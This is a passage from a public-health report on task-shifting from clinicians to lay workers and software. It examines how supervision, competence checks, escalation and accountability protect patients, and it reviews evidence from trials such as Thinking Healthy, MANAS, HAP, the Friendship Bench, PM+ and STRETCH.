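# Replacing supervised health workers with AI: what happens to human oversight

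## Task-shifting and the human oversight around it

Task-shifting, or task-sharing, means moving a health task from more specialised workers to workers with shorter training. For example, a nurse may start HIV treatment that only a doctor used to start, or a lay counsellor may give a course of talking therapy that would otherwise need a psychologist. In the official model, someone more qualified sets limits on the new worker's tasks, reviews the work, and takes over the care of patients who turn out to be too ill for that worker to treat. Health services and companies are now giving some of the same tasks to software, but these safeguards do not automatically come with them. Anyone who cites the record of lay health workers as a reason to trust software with their work has to ask how much of that record is due to the workers and how much to the more qualified staff who support them.

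### Why health systems shift tasks

Task-shifting was in use before the term was. The Alma-Ata Declaration of 1978, the founding international statement on primary health care, already recognised the role of community health workers, who usually live in the places they serve and have short training. The term spread with HIV programmes in the 2000s, when drugs became affordable faster than countries could train doctors to prescribe them. In January 2008 health ministers and HIV specialists met in Addis Ababa for the first international conference on task-shifting. The World Health Organization (WHO) press release for the meeting, *Global health leaders convene to tackle HIV/AIDS and health worker crises* (2008), gave two reasons for shifting tasks: it frees doctors' and nurses' time, and it quickly enlarges the workforce.

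The shortage of health workers behind task-shifting has shrunk but remains. According to WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*, in 2016 the organisation projected a shortfall of 18 million workers. By 2022 the projection for 2030 was 10 million, and WHO has since raised it to 11 million because progress has slowed. Age makes the shortage worse, as a quarter of the world's doctors, and a third of those in high-income countries, are over 55, according to a September 2026 WHO warning reported by Holley-Spiess (2026) in *Personal-Engpass*. African countries alone face a projected gap of more than six million health professionals by 2035, according to Global Issues' *More health workers, stronger systems* (2026).

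*Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) estimated a far larger shortage than WHO's figure. It found that the world needs another 34.4 million doctors, nurses, midwives, dentists and pharmacists, a number also reported in MDLinx's *Women account for nearly 70% of the global health workforce* (2026). The two estimates do not contradict each other, because this one measures the shortfall from a moderate level of universal health coverage, while WHO's is a projection for 2030.

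The case for delegating was particularly strong in mental health care. Javadi, Feldhaus and colleagues (2017), in *Applying systems thinking to task shifting for mental health using lay providers*, cite a study of 17 countries in which only 20% of people with common mental disorders had received treatment in the previous year, and only 10% had received at least minimally adequate treatment. Lay health workers, who have no professional health qualification but have trained for a limited set of care tasks, take the less complex cases so that specialists have time for the rest. The category is broad. Javadi and colleagues included programmes with up to three years of training, and some of the workers they describe may not have basic literacy.

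They list regular supervision among the conditions that help task-shifting succeed, and the burden of supervising among the reasons senior professionals resist it. The need for supervision is hard to reconcile with that burden, because a district that delegates therapy for lack of psychologists has few psychologists to supervise the people it delegates to.

### What the WHO guidelines ask for

In its task-shifting guidelines, issued in the same year as the Addis Ababa conference, WHO asks countries to define each role and the competencies it requires, train workers to a common standard, and tie that training to certification. It also says that every worker should have regular supervision and clinical mentoring from people competent to supervise, and that managers should assess performance against the defined role.

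A decade later, WHO (2018) gave more detail in its guideline on community health worker programmes. The length of training should depend on the scope of the work, what the trainees already know and the conditions they will practise in. Supervised practical experience should take priority over theory. Trainees should learn how to refer patients and why they must stay within their role. WHO suggests that the health workers who will later supervise the trainees help teach them, which gives supervisors some idea of what new workers can do before they start seeing patients.

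Trainees then need formal certification, which requires them to demonstrate the technical and personal skills for the job, not just attend a course. WHO says each supervisor should have few enough workers to give them meaningful and regular support. Supervisors should be trained to supervise, and they should coach workers, observe them delivering care, and use performance data and community feedback. The guideline also advises programmes to assess the quality of supervision.

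WHO rates the evidence for both certification and supervision as very low certainty, and makes both recommendations conditional. The reviewers found four studies on certification, all about how small groups of workers perceived the process. They found thirteen on supervision, but these typically did not compare one way of supervising with another. The guideline therefore describes the official model well but offers little evidence about which parts of it protect patients.

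### Five functions of oversight

"Supervision" in these documents covers several different jobs, and a service can keep one of them while losing another. Five bear directly on the safety of patients:

- A scope limit is a rule on which patients and tasks a worker or system may handle. Community health workers in Mali, for example, train to treat acute malnutrition only when it has no complications.
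- A competence check is a test that a worker or system must pass before handling patients without close supervision.
- Case review is a more qualified person's regular examination of care already given, from notes, recordings or discussion.
- Escalation means passing a patient to someone more qualified when a danger sign appears or the case reaches a limit. The same workers in Mali learn to refer anyone with convulsions or difficulty breathing.
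- Accountability means that a named person or body has the power to stop or change the care and the duty to answer for it.

The example of an invented patient, Mrs Banda, shows how they work together. She comes to a district clinic because she cannot sleep. The clinic has no psychologist, and the nearest psychiatric nurse works at a hospital an hour away, but it has a lay counsellor, a former shop assistant who trained for some weeks. Months before Mrs Banda's visit, he passed the competence check, which required him to conduct practice sessions in front of an examiner. The examiner failed two others from the same course.

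The counsellor goes through the PHQ-9 with Mrs Banda. This standard screening form for depression has nine questions and a top score of 27. She scores 16. The programme allows lay counsellors to treat adults who score between 10 and 19. Anyone who scores higher, hears voices or has recently attempted suicide goes to the nurse. Mrs Banda falls within this scope limit. The last question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, and she answers "not at all".

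Treatment follows a manual. In weekly sessions, the counsellor and the patient plan small activities that she has given up, such as visiting her sister, and talk about how the last ones went. The manual also limits what the counsellor may do and for whom. He does not give advice about medication or invent his own therapies.

Every Thursday, the counsellors from several clinics meet their supervisor, a psychologist, for case review. They bring notes and play parts of their recordings. In one recording, Mrs Banda mentions that she no longer eats with her family, and the counsellor turns to the next page of the manual. The psychologist tells him to return to her remark next time. Case review covers only the cases the counsellors bring and the parts of the recordings the group has time to hear.

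In the fourth session Mrs Banda says that her children would manage better without her. The counsellor has learned to treat such a remark as a danger sign, so he puts the manual aside and asks her directly whether she is thinking about suicide. She says yes. He stays with her and telephones the psychologist, who arranges for the psychiatric nurse to see her that afternoon. This escalation, a single step on a flow chart, required the counsellor to notice the remark, the psychologist to answer the telephone and the nurse to have room for another patient.

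The programme's clinical director reviews the case afterwards. The director can rewrite the referral rule, send the counsellor for more training or suspend the service, and would have had to face the family if things had gone badly. This is accountability in the practical sense, which overlaps with legal liability but is not the same thing.

The functions can partly make up for one another's failures, though some work more slowly than others. The screening form did not detect the danger because Mrs Banda denied it. If the counsellor had also missed her remark, the psychologist might have caught it on a recording at the next Thursday meeting, but that would have been days late, and only if he happened to bring that recording. And if no one had answered the telephone that afternoon, even the strictest examination of the counsellor would not have helped Mrs Banda then.

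### Augmentation and substitution

Augmentation adds software to care while the people who gave or supervised it remain, whereas substitution replaces people who gave, watched or supervised care with software. The same program can be used for either. The clinic augments the counsellor's work if the program suggests questions to him while he sits with Mrs Banda, and substitutes for him if it gives her the tablet and dismisses him. A study of the counsellor and the program working together can't be used to judge the program alone, because the counsellor may have corrected an unknown number of its mistakes.

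Job titles don't reliably show which of the two has happened. If software starts reading every session transcript, a clinic might respond by giving its psychologist sixty counsellors to supervise instead of eight. No one has lost a job, but the psychologist no longer examines most of what she used to, and software now does much of the case review.

Substitution can happen at three places: the worker, the supervisor, and the person who receives escalations.

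If software replaces the counsellor, Mrs Banda talks to a program, while the psychologist and the nurse keep their roles. All five functions can continue in principle, but the clinic has to rebuild each of them. Unlike a counsellor's examination, which assesses one person, a test of a program applies to every copy of it. This saves a lot of work if the test is good, but a poor test lets the same fault into every clinic. The counsellor used to choose which cases to bring to Thursday's case review, partly by which ones worried him. Someone must now decide which of the program's conversations the psychologist will read.

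When software replaces the supervisor, a human counsellor still treats the patient, and the software scores recordings of his sessions. Coverage may well improve, because a psychologist with an hour a week hears only a few minutes of each counsellor's work, while software can process all of it. But the counsellor also telephoned the psychologist for help in the fourth session, and she had the authority to tell him to stop. Nobody will have those duties after she leaves unless the clinic assigns them to another named person.

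The person who receives escalations is the easiest to forget because most patients never meet them. If the counsellor's call went to a program instead, the program might rate Mrs Banda's risk and book her an appointment for the following week. Escalation is supposed to move a patient to someone more qualified, so a service that sends the call to software has to show that the software judges suicide risk better than the counsellor does. The service also has to provide whatever the nurse would have provided next, such as an examination, a bed or a visit to the family. A wrong decision at this point is harder to catch because there is no further level of escalation.

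A service can replace people at two or all three of these places. Testing each program separately would then miss the combined risk, because each safeguard depends on a person at the next step. For example, a counselling program may send an alert at the right moment, but the alert protects nobody if a second program marks it as routine.

### Oversight that nobody wrote down

Some oversight is not written into any protocol. Where people answer calls side by side, a nurse overhears a colleague ask how long the baby has been breathing like that and leans across, though nobody assigned the nurse to listen. At her clinic, the receptionist remarks that Mrs Banda looks thinner than last week. The counsellor, who lives two streets from her, hears that she has not opened her market stall.

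Checks like these depend on people working near one another with a little attention to spare. They cost nothing extra, so no budget or job description records them. A manager who plans to replace the counsellor will work from the written duties, which are to screen, treat, keep notes and refer. Software might carry out all of these, but the receptionist would still have nobody to make that remark to. The clinic never counted the problems that people caught this way, so its figures won't show the loss.

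Part of this informal checking has an official counterpart. WHO recommends that communities help choose and monitor their health workers, which is easier when the worker is a neighbour. Workers also check the system above them. A counsellor who knows that the hospital nurse is away on Fridays will ring someone else, and he may refuse a manager's instruction to keep a patient who should be referred under the rules. WHO also lists senior, experienced community health workers among the people who can supervise others, but a programme that stops employing junior workers will eventually have none to promote.

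This unrecorded checking has limits. Overhearing is unreliable, and the neighbour who notices the closed stall may also gossip about the reason. Many lay workers have no colleagues within earshot. Replacing a counsellor who visits remote farms alone therefore removes much less of this checking than replacing one who works in a busy call room, even though the two jobs may have the same written description.

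## What trials of lay health workers found, and how the workers were supervised

The evidence for having lay workers like Mrs Banda's counsellor deliver therapy comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the new service and who gets the comparison. Five of the best known trials tested talking treatments delivered by lay health workers in Pakistan, India and Zimbabwe. A sixth trial, STRETCH, tested whether nurses in South Africa could take over HIV prescribing from doctors. In four of the five therapy trials, the lay workers' patients ended up with less depression or anxiety than the comparison patients. In the fifth, this was true only at public clinics. Psychologists, psychiatrists or researchers supported the lay workers throughout, and in some trials listened to their sessions.

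Four of the six teams randomised whole clinics or districts instead of single patients. This stops a worker who has learned the new method from using it on comparison patients, but it gives weaker evidence than randomising the same number of patients individually, because patients at one clinic tend to be similar. Comparison patients usually received "enhanced usual care", which means ordinary treatment plus an extra step, such as telling the doctor that the patient had screened positive for depression. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how large or small the true effect could plausibly be.

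### Talking treatments in Pakistan, India and Zimbabwe

The Thinking Healthy Programme used Pakistan's Lady Health Workers, village women with secondary schooling who each look after about 100 households. *Cognitive behaviour therapy-based intervention by community health workers for mothers with depression* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2008) randomised 40 rural council areas near Rawalpindi and enrolled 903 women in late pregnancy who had major depression. In half the areas, the workers learned simple cognitive behavioural techniques from a manual and used them in 16 sessions, from the last month of pregnancy until many months after the birth. In the other half, workers without this training made the same number of visits. Six months after the birth, 23% of mothers in the programme had major depression, against 53% in the comparison group (adjusted odds ratio 0.22, 0.14 to 0.36), and the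 gap was just as wide at a year.

The trial's famous effect on depression was a secondary outcome. The researchers designed the study to test whether treating mothers would help their babies grow, and they found no significant difference in weight or height. At 12 months, babies in the programme were 0.17 standard deviations taller for their age (−0.02 to 0.35). They also had less diarrhoea and more complete immunisation. The effect on depression is still convincing because it is very large and the psychiatrists who interviewed the mothers did not know which areas had the programme.

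The comparison was also demanding. Workers in both groups had monthly supervision, and researchers checked that they made their visits, which rarely happens in ordinary practice. About 47% of mothers in the comparison group had recovered by six months, whereas Rahman and colleagues had earlier found that only 24% of depressed mothers in the same area recovered without treatment. Regular visits from a health worker may have helped even without the therapy.

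*Effectiveness of an intervention led by lay health counsellors* (Patel, Weiss and colleagues, 2010) reports the MANAS trial in Goa, India, which tested care by a team of a lay counsellor, a clinic doctor and a visiting psychiatrist. The trial covered 24 clinics, half public and half private, and 2,796 adults who had screened positive for depression or anxiety. The counsellor, who had no health background, explained the symptoms to every patient and taught simple ways to relieve them. Patients who were more ill, or who did not improve, could have antidepressants from the doctor, interpersonal psychotherapy from the counsellor, or both. Interpersonal psychotherapy deals with problems such as grief, disputes and changes of role. The psychiatrist saw the hardest cases.

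After six months, 65.0% of patients with a confirmed diagnosis had recovered in the intervention group and 52.9% in the comparison group (risk ratio 1.22, 1.00 to 1.47). All of the benefit came from the public clinics, where 65.9% recovered with the programme and 42.5% without it (risk ratio 1.55, 1.02 to 2.35). In private clinics, 64.1% recovered with the programme and 65.9% without it (risk ratio 0.95, 0.74 to 1.22). The programme brought patients at public clinics up to a recovery rate that private clinics already reached with enhanced usual care. *Lay health worker led intervention for depressive and anxiety disorders in India* (Patel, Weiss and colleagues, 2011) reported that the benefit at the public clinics lasted. Over 12 months, depression and anxiety were 30% less common there with the programme among patients who had a diagnosis at the start (risk ratio 0.70, 0.53 to 0.92).

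MANAS combined counsellors with doctors, a psychiatrist and, at the public clinics, free antidepressants, so nobody can credit its results to the counsellors alone. A trial of the Healthy Activity Program (HAP), also in Goa, came closer to isolating the counsellors' effect. *The Healthy Activity Program (HAP), a lay counsellor-delivered brief psychological treatment* (Patel, Weobong and colleagues, 2017) reports on 495 adults at ten public clinics who scored above 14 on the PHQ-9, the depression form that Mrs Banda filled in. All of them had enhanced usual care, and half also had six to eight sessions, mostly at home, of behavioural activation, in which the patient plans and resumes worthwhile activities.

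At three months, 64% of the counselled patients scored below 10 on the PHQ-9, the trial's definition of remission, against 39% of the others (prevalence ratio 1.61, 1.34 to 1.93). Their average score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a longer symptom questionnaire, was 7.57 points lower than the others' (4.86 to 10.27). The most severely depressed patients benefited most. *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme* reports that by 12 months the difference on the Beck scale had shrunk to 4.45 points (1.63 to 7.26). It shrank because the comparison patients partly caught up, while the counselled patients' scores hardly changed after treatment.

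The largest effect came from Zimbabwe, which had ten psychiatrists for 13 million people. A lay worker meets a patient on the Friendship Bench, a wooden seat in a discreet spot outside the clinic, and helps them choose one problem, such as unemployment, and work out a practical plan for it. Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of a primary care-based psychological intervention on symptoms*, randomised 24 clinics in Harare and enrolled 573 adults, about 40% of them with HIV. The comparison patients saw a nurse, who could offer brief counselling, medication or referral. After six months, the Friendship Bench patients averaged 3.81 on a locally developed symptom scale that runs from 0 to 14, and the comparison patients averaged 8.90. The adjusted difference was 4.86 points (4.10 to 5.63). Symptoms of depression remained in 13.7% of the Friendship Bench patients and 49.9% of the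 comparison patients.

A few features of the trial may have made the programme look more effective than it was. The comparison patients had started at about 10.4 points, so they barely improved in half a year. The interviewers did not know which clinics had the programme, but Chibanda and colleagues concede that the interviewers could have guessed from seeing the bench. The programme also included text messages and an optional support group, where patients crocheted bags to sell, and the trial could not separate the effects of these from the effect of the therapy.

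WHO developed Problem Management Plus (PM+) as a short treatment for people living through conflict or other hardship. Its five weekly 90-minute sessions combine problem solving, stress management, behavioural activation and help with finding social support. WHO held back wider use until trials had shown that it worked. *Problem Management Plus (PM+) for common mental disorders in a humanitarian setting* (Sijbrandij, Farooq and colleagues, 2015) describes the plan for the first trial, with 346 patients at three health centres in Peshawar, Pakistan. The comparison patients saw their primary care doctors. Atif Rahman and colleagues published the results in JAMA in 2016. Three months after treatment, PM+ patients scored 2.77 points lower than comparison patients for anxiety (1.98 to 3.56) and 2.98 points lower for depression (2.22 to 3.74), each on a 21-point scale.

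### HIV treatment by nurses

Unlike these trials, STRETCH involved qualified nurses, who took over prescribing from doctors. South Africa's Free State province had too few doctors to start patients on antiretroviral drugs, and many patients were dying while they waited. *Implementing nurse-initiated and managed antiretroviral treatment (NIMART) in South Africa* recounts that some people also worried about whether nurses could prescribe these drugs safely, so the province tested the change in a trial instead of simply adopting it.

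*Streamlining tasks and roles to expand treatment and care for HIV*, the trial's protocol, describes a plan to randomise 31 clinics and follow two groups of patients. The main outcome was time to death for patients not yet on treatment and viral suppression (the drugs keeping the virus at a low level in the blood) for those already on it. At the comparison clinics, nurses identified eligible patients and sent them to a doctor at a hospital for the prescription.

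*Interventions to improve antiretroviral therapy adherence among adolescents* reports that, among 5,238 patients, viral suppression was 1.1 percentage points more common at the clinics where nurses prescribed (−2.3 to 4.6). Patients at those clinics also had slightly higher immune cell counts. In the 2012 trial report in the Lancet, Lara Fairall and colleagues found that about a fifth of the patients not yet on treatment died in each group (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.76 to 1.15). Similar results are good here because the purpose of having nurses prescribe was to treat more people without making their care worse.

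### Supervision in the six trials

The table shows how the workers were trained and supervised. The PM+ entries come from its protocol, so they describe what the team planned. The Friendship Bench entries come from the trial report and the protocol, Chibanda, Bowers and colleagues (2015), *The Friendship Bench programme*. The MANAS entries draw on a protocol by Patel, Kirkwood and colleagues (2008), *Improving the outcomes of primary care attenders with common mental disorders*. For STRETCH, the details of training and management come from *Task shifting and integration of HIV care into primary care*.

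| Trial | Training | Supervision | Checks on sessions | Patients excluded | Where high-risk patients went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Healthy, 2008 | 2 days, and a 1-day refresher after 4 months | Monthly half-day groups with experienced members of the research team | Researchers checked attendance; no recordings reported | Serious physical illness, pregnancy-related illness, substantial disability, psychosis | No route reported; the rural areas had no specialist mental health service |
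| MANAS, 2010 | 2 months | A psychiatrist visited about once a month and took telephone calls | No recordings in the protocol | Urgent medical need; hearing, speech or cognitive difficulties that ruled out an interview | The psychiatrist, at any stage of treatment |
| STRETCH, 2012 | Outreach teaching by nurse supervisors, with a written guideline | Local management teams and a coordinator | Not applicable to prescribing | Nurses renewed prescriptions only for patients with an undetectable virus, no severe side effects and no new opportunistic infection | Doctors |
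| Friendship Bench, 2016 | 9 days | Weekly groups with a psychologist or senior team member; health promotion officers on call | All sessions recorded; clinicians used a checklist | Suicidal intent, psychosis, dementia, intoxication, current psychiatric care, end-stage AIDS, pregnancy or recent birth | A supervisor, then a psychologist or psychiatrist |
| PM+, 2016 | 8 days | Weekly, from supervisors who themselves had monthly supervision from a clinical psychologist | Independent assessors observed 10% of sessions | Suicide risk, severe mental disorder, severe cognitive impairment | A doctor or specialist, depending on the event |
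| HAP, 2017 | 3-week workshop, then a 6-month internship | Weekly peer-led groups of four to six; individual supervision twice a month | Peers and experts rated a random 10% of recordings | Pregnancy, urgent medical need, inability to communicate clearly | Specialist care if treatment failed; doctors had guidelines on psychiatric referral |

Training lasted from two days to about seven months, and its length did not track the size of the effect. The Lady Health Workers had the shortest course, but they were already experienced at visiting families, and the therapy was added to work they knew. HAP's counsellors started with less experience and went through a nearly textbook competence check. They treated patients during their internship, and only those who met a set standard in role plays and in ratings of their therapy went on to the trial.

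Eleven counsellors passed. Five local specialists trained and supervised them, and an international expert in behavioural activation supervised the specialists. That is roughly one specialist for every two counsellors, which a district short of psychologists could not sustain. In HAP, the counsellors shared the work of supervision by rating one another's recordings in weekly groups. Their average score, 2.58, was almost the same as the experts' 2.55. An independent expert who rated a separate sample gave slightly higher scores, averaging 2.76. If peers can judge the quality of routine sessions about as well as specialists can, a service can review many more of them. Similar averages don't show whether peers would catch the occasional dangerous mistake. The whole treatment, including training, supervision and salaries, cost $66 per patient in 2015 international dollars.

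The Friendship Bench used health promotion officers already employed by the city to supervise its lay workers, who were all women and on average 53 years old. The officers were to have master's-level education and two months of training in common mental disorders, and they could consult psychologists and psychiatrists. If nobody was available at the clinic during a difficult session, the lay worker could telephone the team. After the third session, the worker repeated the symptom questionnaire, and a psychiatrist assessed any patient whose score had risen by one point or more or who had thoughts of suicide.

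Some of these arrangements existed for the research. Chibanda and colleagues recorded every session to check that workers followed the manual, because the trial could not properly test problem-solving therapy if they gave something else. A clinic that adopts the Friendship Bench does not have this reason to record sessions, and may see recording as a burden. Trials also have committees that can question how the work is going, but this accountability ends with the study. Rahman and colleagues knew that their supervision would be hard to reproduce. They suggested that Lady Health Workers could meet in peer groups where no trained supervisor was available, but their trial did not test this.

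The exclusions were another safeguard, and they matter to anyone applying the results elsewhere. The Friendship Bench team sent people with suicidal intent to a hospital before the trial began, though it kept those with suicidal thoughts and no intent, who made up 13% of participants. PM+ excluded anyone at risk of suicide. A service that gives the same therapy to everyone who asks is therefore treating people on whom neither trial has any evidence. MANAS and HAP did not list suicide risk as a reason for exclusion, which makes their results more relevant to an ordinary clinic. MANAS had a psychiatrist to whom the counsellor could pass such a patient at any stage. (How well referral works in practice is a separate matter, and so is how much of the benefit came from supervision, which none of the six trials varied on its own.)

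### Evidence from larger groups of trials

Six well-known trials could give too rosy a picture, because successful trials are more likely to become well known. Reviews that gather every eligible trial partly correct for this. When Chibanda and colleagues planned the Friendship Bench trial, they relied on a 2013 review from Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of health research. The review combined six trials of lay workers treating common mental disorders. The pooled benefit was 0.75 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.29, so the lay workers' patients did better by an amount between slight and very large.

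The 2021 edition of the Cochrane review grew to 95 trials from low- and middle-income countries. It covered nurses, doctors and other primary care staff as well as lay workers, and a wider range of conditions. It found promising benefits for depression, anxiety and several other problems, but the certainty of most of the main findings was low or moderate. In Cochrane's system, low certainty means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate. These more cautious findings are a better guide to what to expect from a new programme than the Friendship Bench result.

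*Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises* describes how Lady Health Workers often had too many other duties to give therapy as well, so researchers later began training volunteer mothers from the same villages, who had even less formal standing. Families and health staff accepted the volunteers, partly because they were local and were mothers themselves. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* lists trials of the volunteer-delivered version in Pakistan and India, which cut the programme from 16 sessions to between 6 and 14, each lasting 30 to 45 minutes.

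### How well the trials measured harm

A treatment can help most patients and still harm a few, for instance if a counsellor continues weekly sessions with someone who needs hospital care. The therapy trials were designed to measure benefit, and they measured harm inconsistently.

HAP has the fullest count of serious events. Patel and colleagues recorded deaths, suicide attempts and unplanned hospital admissions. Nine patients in the counselling group and ten in the comparison group had such an event. In the counselling group, two patients died, four attempted suicide and three had unplanned admissions. In the comparison group, none died, three attempted suicide and seven had unplanned admissions. HAP's definition of a serious event left out other ways therapy can go wrong, such as a breach of confidence, a danger sign the counsellor missed, or a patient who steadily got worse without reaching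 hospital.

In MANAS, Patel and colleagues counted three deaths and four suicide attempts with the programme, and six deaths and six attempts without it. No one died by suicide. Committees received figures on deaths, suicide attempts and hospital stays at least every three months, but the trial's protocol had no stopping rules, the thresholds of harm at which a trial must end early. The protocol's explanation was that serious adverse events were "not expected", because none of the treatments was experimental. But the patients were at more risk than that suggests. When interviewers asked directly, 14% of participants reported a suicide plan or attempt during the following year.

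The Friendship Bench report has one sentence on harm, which says there was no evidence of it. At six months, 6 patients in the programme and 32 in the comparison group had suicidal thoughts, which is encouraging, but the text gives no separate count of deaths or suicide attempts. The team also had data on patients who got worse during treatment, from the questionnaire after the third session, but used it to guide their care and not for research.

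In the Thinking Healthy trial, infant deaths appear only in the diagram that accounts for participants who left the study. By six months, 25 babies had died in the programme group and 15 in the comparison group, a difference that Rahman and colleagues do not discuss. Total losses were similar in the two groups, because the same diagram lists 15 miscarriages, abortions and stillbirths in the programme group and 21 in the comparison group. Together, that makes 40 losses among 463 women (8.6%) and 36 among 440 (8.2%). The difference in infant deaths is most likely due to chance, but a trial whose main purpose was to improve infant health should have analysed it.

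PM+ had the most thorough written procedure for adverse events. Staff were to record any event that a participant mentioned or that they noticed themselves. The chair of an independent board was to review serious events within 48 hours, and the board was to review all events twice a month.

The main problem was that the trials were too small to detect rare harms, and better counting would not have solved it. HAP's seven suicide attempts give a relative risk of about 1.35, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 6, so the data are compatible with counselling preventing two thirds of attempts or increasing them sixfold. In MANAS the interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.5, even before adjusting for the randomisation of whole clinics. If none of 1,360 patients in a programme dies by suicide, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 450.

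A standard formula shows how large a trial would have to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in risk from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

patients. In HAP's comparison group 1.2% of patients attempted suicide. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 1,900 patients in each group, nearly eight times as many as HAP had. For a death that happens to one patient in 1,000, detecting a doubling would take about 23,500 in each group. Randomising by clinic would push both numbers higher.

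Small counts are even less reliable when patients drop out. MANAS recorded 19 deaths and suicide attempts in the whole trial, but it had no six-month outcome for 200 patients in the programme group and 167 in the comparison group. A few unrecorded events among the missing patients could change which group had more.

The evidence on suicidal thoughts is much better, because they are common enough for a trial of a few hundred people to measure. In HAP, 21% of counselled patients reported suicidal thoughts or attempts in the previous three months, compared with 35% of the others (prevalence ratio 0.61, 0.45 to 0.83). At MANAS's public clinics, suicide plans or attempts fell by 36% among patients with a diagnosis (risk ratio 0.64, 0.42 to 0.98). It would be odd for a treatment to reduce suicidal thoughts this much and increase suicides overall. It could still fail particular patients, such as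 one whose counsellor did not recognise an emergency, and the group average would not show that.

STRETCH provided more evidence about safety because death was one of its main outcomes and many patients died. The upper end of the confidence interval for deaths makes it unlikely that moving prescriptions to nurses raised the death rate by more than 15%. Among patients already on treatment, a fall in viral suppression of more than 2.3 percentage points is similarly unlikely.

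## Whether supervision itself makes delegated care safe

Better-qualified people supervised the lay workers in the therapy trials. A trial that compares supervised counsellors with usual care measures the combined effect of the counsellors and their supervision, so it can't show what the counsellors would have achieved alone. More trials of the same kind don't solve this problem. *Lay Counselor Delivery of Trauma-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (TF-CBT)* reviews ten trials of lay counsellors treating the effects of trauma, and in all ten the counsellors were supervised throughout. Eight trials reported how often supervision took place, and in seven of those it was weekly.

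To find out what supervision contributes, researchers have to vary it while keeping the workers, their training and their patients the same. Few have done this, and most of those measured whether workers followed guidelines, which is related to patient harm but isn't a direct measure of it.

### The apprenticeship model

In *Building capacity in mental health interventions in low resource countries*, Murray, Dorsey and colleagues (2011) describe an apprenticeship model of training and supervision that they developed with more than 100 lay counsellors in 12 countries. They contrast it with "train and hope", where counsellors attend a course and then get little or no support. The apprenticeship has three levels. A trainer, usually a foreign expert in the therapy, teaches and supervises a few local supervisors, who in turn supervise the counsellors.

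Candidates may first do a role play, which trainers score on criteria such as how well the person takes criticism. In the course, about an hour of coached role play follows every half hour of lecture. The counsellors then meet in practice groups, still without patients. After that, each takes one or two pilot cases under close supervision, and the supervisor and trainer decide together whether the counsellor is ready for more. Supervisors also treat a pilot case, preferably a week or two before their counsellors do, so that they run into the difficulties first.

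The supervisor and the trainer talk every week, typically over Skype. Murray and colleagues insist on "objective reporting". The trainer cannot check a report that a role play went well, so the trainer asks what each person said. Counsellors later learn to report their sessions to the supervisor in the same way. In Zambia, a counsellor could not shift a patient's belief that she was worthless. The supervisor asked for an exact account of the session and noticed how often religion came up, which a summary would probably have left out. He suggested asking the patient what God would say about the thought, and the trainer agreed that this fitted the therapy.

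Even a detailed account of a session relies on the counsellor's self-report, and research in Western countries has found that therapists' reports of their own sessions agree poorly with independent ratings. The model therefore also includes live or taped observation where patients accept it. In many of the projects, counsellors also went through a list of 10 to 15 symptoms with the patient at every session, and the supervisor reviewed the answers. This can alert the supervisor that a patient is getting worse even if the counsellor thinks the sessions are going well.

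Each project writes a safety plan for emergencies with a local mental health specialist, because a trainer on another continent cannot examine a suicidal patient and a supervisor who was recently a lay counsellor may not know how. This was easy in southern Iraq because all the supervisors were physicians or psychiatrists. In Zambia, where specialists were scarce, the team had to arrange outside help, for example from a hospital or a university psychology department. Two programmes that follow the same model can therefore offer very different protection to a patient in danger.

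Other teams have used stricter supervision. Counsellors in a South African district had live supervision on site for all eight sessions of the treatment until they were competent, according to *Challenges and opportunities for implementation and dissemination of a task-sharing counselling intervention*. Weekly group meetings followed, and the counsellors could telephone the supervisor at any time. Under the plan in *An evaluation of a combined psychological and parenting intervention for HIV-positive women*, no counsellor sees a patient until a psychologist has watched her role plays and judged her competent.

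Murray and colleagues call supervision one of the most important factors in getting counsellors to deliver a therapy properly. They base this on their own experience and on reviews of training, mostly for therapists in the United States and Europe. They did not compare the apprenticeship with a version without supervision.

### What a pass mark covers

Competence checks screen out some workers as well as helping others improve. *Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries* (Singla, Weobong and colleagues, 2014) describes how the programme in Goa that ran the HAP trial selected its counsellors. Of 188 applicants, 31 completed the training. They sat a 150-question exam with a pass mark of 80% and performed role plays, and 19 of them went on to treat patients under supervision. After four months, 12 had reached the required standard. A service that copies the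 supervision exactly but keeps everyone who finishes its course would therefore have less rigorously selected workers than the trial did.

Many programmes use ENACT, a scale on which an observer rates 18 skills from 1 to 3. Its developers recommend a pass mark of 80% of the maximum score. *Using technology to scale-up training and supervision of community health workers* (Rahman, Akhtar and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that used ENACT in Swat, northern Pakistan. The researchers randomised 80 Lady Health Workers between two ways of learning the Thinking Healthy Programme. Specialists trained and supervised half of them in person. The other half learned from a tablet application with their usual supervisors, who met monthly over Skype with a psychology graduate, who in turn met monthly with a specialist.

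Right after the five-day course, workers with layered supervision averaged 25.0 out of 48 and those with specialist supervision averaged 27.3, both far below the pass mark of 38. Three months later, the averages were 44.5 and 43.6, and 55 of the 60 reassessed workers passed. Layered supervision did as well as specialist supervision, within the five-point margin the team had set beforehand, and it cost $117 per worker instead of $170.

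The rise from about 26 to 44 may well be strong evidence that a course alone is not enough and that supervised practice makes up the difference. But both groups had supervision, so practice alone could explain the rise. A quarter of the workers also missed the second assessment, and by then the assessors had switched from role plays to real sessions.

The Swat trial has a more serious gap for safety, because the team left out ENACT's items on confidentiality and risk management, two of its 18, as "more clinical". The trial shows that specialists can supervise at a distance without loss of counselling skill, but it has no data on whether the workers could handle a suicidal mother.

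A total score can also hide a dangerous weakness. On the 16-item version, a worker could get the lowest mark on five skills and the highest on the other eleven, and still reach 38. *Training and supervision of lay mental health workers in community-based interventions* (Kasujja, Asiimwe and colleagues, 2026) reports an 85% threshold in one Ugandan family programme, which has the same problem. A competence check meant to protect patients needs some items that every worker must pass.

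### Recordings and peer supervision

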